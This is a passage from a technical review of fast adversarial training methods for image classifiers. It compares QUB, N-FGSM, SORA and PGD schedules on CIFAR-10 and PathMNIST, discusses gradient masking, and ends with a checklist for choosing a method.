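QUB bounds the loss at the perturbation found, which is not necessarily the worst one. If an attack returned the clean picture, z′ would equal z and the bound would equal the clean loss, however large φ(θ) was. An upper bound on φ(θ) would require maximising QUB over the whole budget, which is another non-concave problem. The method therefore depends on its attack finding strong perturbations. With random-start FGSM on a ResNet-18, QUB lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.34% to 38.48%, a drop that You and Lee attribute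 to poor perturbations.

QUB helped when the attacks were better. The next table covers ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the "fading" version, the weight on QUB falls linearly from one to zero during training while the weight on the usual loss rises.

| Attack | Outer loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Usual | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
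| N-FGSM | QUB | 80.76% | 47.00% | 0.70 |
| N-FGSM | QUB, fading | 80.77% | 46.60% | 0.70 |
| PGD-10 | Usual | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |
| PGD-10 | QUB | 80.24% | 49.91% | 2.64 |
| PGD-10 | QUB, fading | 82.78% | 49.02% | 2.64 |

The extra time comes mainly from processing the clean picture as well as the perturbed one. On 1,000 test pictures, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was generally smaller for networks trained with QUB, so the method also reduces curvature.

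The gains are small compared with the uncertainty. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, and a second comparison in the same paper lists N-FGSM with the usual loss at 48.98%. That is 3.8 points higher than the table's figure for what should be the same setting, a difference about twice the gain from QUB. The hours are also approximate, since N-FGSM reportedly took as long as ordinary training (0.57 hours) despite needing twice as many passes.

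QUB helps less as the budget grows. For PGD-10 training, it added 2.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, 1.7 at 8/255, 1.4 at 12/255 and 0.7 at 16/255.

### Spending inner steps late in training

The most direct remedy is a longer inner search. Wang and colleagues used the first-order gap (FOSC) of the perturbations to study when the extra steps matter. In a 120-epoch PGD run, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so good perturbations were easiest to find early. Training with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD-10 afterwards produced a more robust final network than using PGD-10 throughout. It also raised the share of late perturbations with a FOSC below 0.1 from under 30% to over 35%.

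The convergence analysis for strongly concave inner problems allows for weak perturbations early in training. Its bound depends on the inner error averaged over all updates, so the first 20 of 120 epochs carry only a sixth of the weight. The analysis does not explain why weak perturbations should improve the result, but Wang and colleagues suspect that strong attacks cause overfitting early in training.

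Their dynamic schedule makes the transition gradual. At epoch t, PGD stops working on a picture once its FOSC falls to

c_t = max(c_max − t·c_max/T′, 0),

where T′ is slightly less than the total number of epochs. The average FOSC of a batch of FGSM perturbations gives a suitable c_max. The check is cheap because PGD needs the same input gradient for its next step. After epoch T′ the threshold is zero, and nearly every picture gets all the allowed steps.

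The simpler switch from FGSM to PGD-10 saves relatively little. Counting the weight update, PGD-10 needs eleven backward passes per batch and FGSM needs two, so using FGSM for 20 of 120 epochs saves about 14% of the backward passes needed for PGD-10 throughout. A longer FGSM phase would save more but risks a collapse, which came between epochs 19 and 23 in several of the earlier FGSM runs at 8/255. A schedule based on FOSC may also stop the search at a low local maximum, because FOSC can't distinguish it from a higher one.

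### Accuracy under one protocol

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because training length, architecture and choice of checkpoint differ. Teymourian and colleagues trained models with many methods in one setting, using a PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) and a budget of 8/255. They averaged accuracies over three runs and used AutoAttack to measure accuracy under attack.

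| Method | Backward passes per update | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | PathMNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| GradAlign | 2, plus second derivatives | 82.40% | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 2, on larger batches | 83.74% | 40.63% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| PGD with two steps | 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% | 40.84% |
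| PGD-10 | 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the single-step methods are within about three points of one another, and N-FGSM and SORA are indistinguishable given the spread between runs. PGD-10 is 2.2 points better than either. Teymourian and colleagues argue that GradAlign restricts the network too much and so reduces clean accuracy, but here its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher than SORA's.

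PathMNIST separates the methods much more clearly. Several methods that work on CIFAR-10 collapse on PathMNIST, and a second PGD step gains five points over the best single-step method for one extra backward pass. Tuning can fix N-FGSM on PathMNIST, where halving its step raised its PGD-10 accuracy from 18.84% to 37.08%, but the same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. A method's stability on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that it will be stable on a different kind of image.

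Architecture also matters. On a wide ResNet, random-start FGSM fell to 0.00% on CIFAR-10, while N-FGSM reached 45.26%. On a small vision transformer, even plain FGSM did not collapse and reached 21.91% on CIFAR-10, close to the 22.21% for two-step PGD, although both scores are far below those of the convolutional networks.

SORA was less robust than N-FGSM in some settings. With a wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, its AutoAttack accuracy was 14.31%, compared with 16.58% for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, its PGD-10 accuracy was 27.12%, compared with 29.23% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

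### Could the penalties merely hide the gradients?

A network can keep a penalty measured at a few points low if its loss is flat at those points and high elsewhere. Gradient-based attacks then fail even though harmful perturbations exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

NuAT, a single-step method in Teymourian and colleagues' comparison, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed batches. A wide ResNet trained with NuAT on CIFAR-10 had 29.37% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.13% under AutoAttack.

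Qin and colleagues tested local linearity regularisation by training with a two-step inner search and then applying their strongest attack. The regularised network had 44.50% accuracy under this attack, while a network from two-step adversarial training had 0%. In a separate comparison, stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained network by 5.6 points, but that of a regularised one by only 2.2. These results are good evidence against gradient masking, but the attacks all follow gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

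AutoAttack addresses this objection more directly because it includes Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. If QUB merely hid gradients, its advantage should be smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. The advantage is instead unchanged for You and Lee's PGD-10-trained ResNet-18, where moving from PGD-50-10 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 3.5 points both with and without QUB.

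On CIFAR-10, the SORA-trained network's accuracy is 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, about the same drop as for a PGD-10-trained network (4.5 points). On PathMNIST, the drop is 8.0 points for SORA and 3.8 for PGD-10 training. With 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, SORA is still far more robust there than the collapsed methods, but its PGD-10 accuracy overstates its robustness.

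### Choosing a method

The following order starts with the cheapest method likely to work and moves to a more expensive one when a test fails.

1. Check the norm. The comparisons above concern ℓ∞ budgets. SORA has an ℓ2 version, which reached 53.72% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, but without an AutoAttack result or a competing method for comparison. For ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, multi-step PGD with the appropriate projection is the safer default. A Krylov search is an option for ℓ2 only if about 40 gradient evaluations per picture are affordable.
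2. If PGD-10 is affordable, use it. Consider adding fading QUB, which costs about 13% more time in the figures above, and using FGSM for the first few epochs.
3. If it is not, and the data are ordinary photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 8/255, start with N-FGSM. SORA costs the same and is worth trying if clean accuracy matters more.
4. For an unfamiliar kind of picture, start with two-step PGD. If even the third backward pass is too expensive, use SORA.
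5. For budgets well above 8/255, do not rely on two-step PGD, which collapsed in some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 16/255. Use PGD-10 if at all possible, and otherwise N-FGSM with frequent checks.
6. For a very large network on which 30-step training would take days, consider local linearity regularisation with a two-step search. It requires a smooth activation function, and its advantage on ImageNet held at 4/255 but not at 16/255.
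7. Whatever the method, record PertAlign during training and run a multi-step attack on held-out pictures at regular intervals. If robustness drops suddenly, return to an earlier checkpoint or to averaged weights that are still robust, and continue with more inner steps.
8. Before accepting the final network, test it with FGSM steps of several sizes and with AutoAttack. If accuracy rises with the step size, or is much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, go back and use a stronger training attack.
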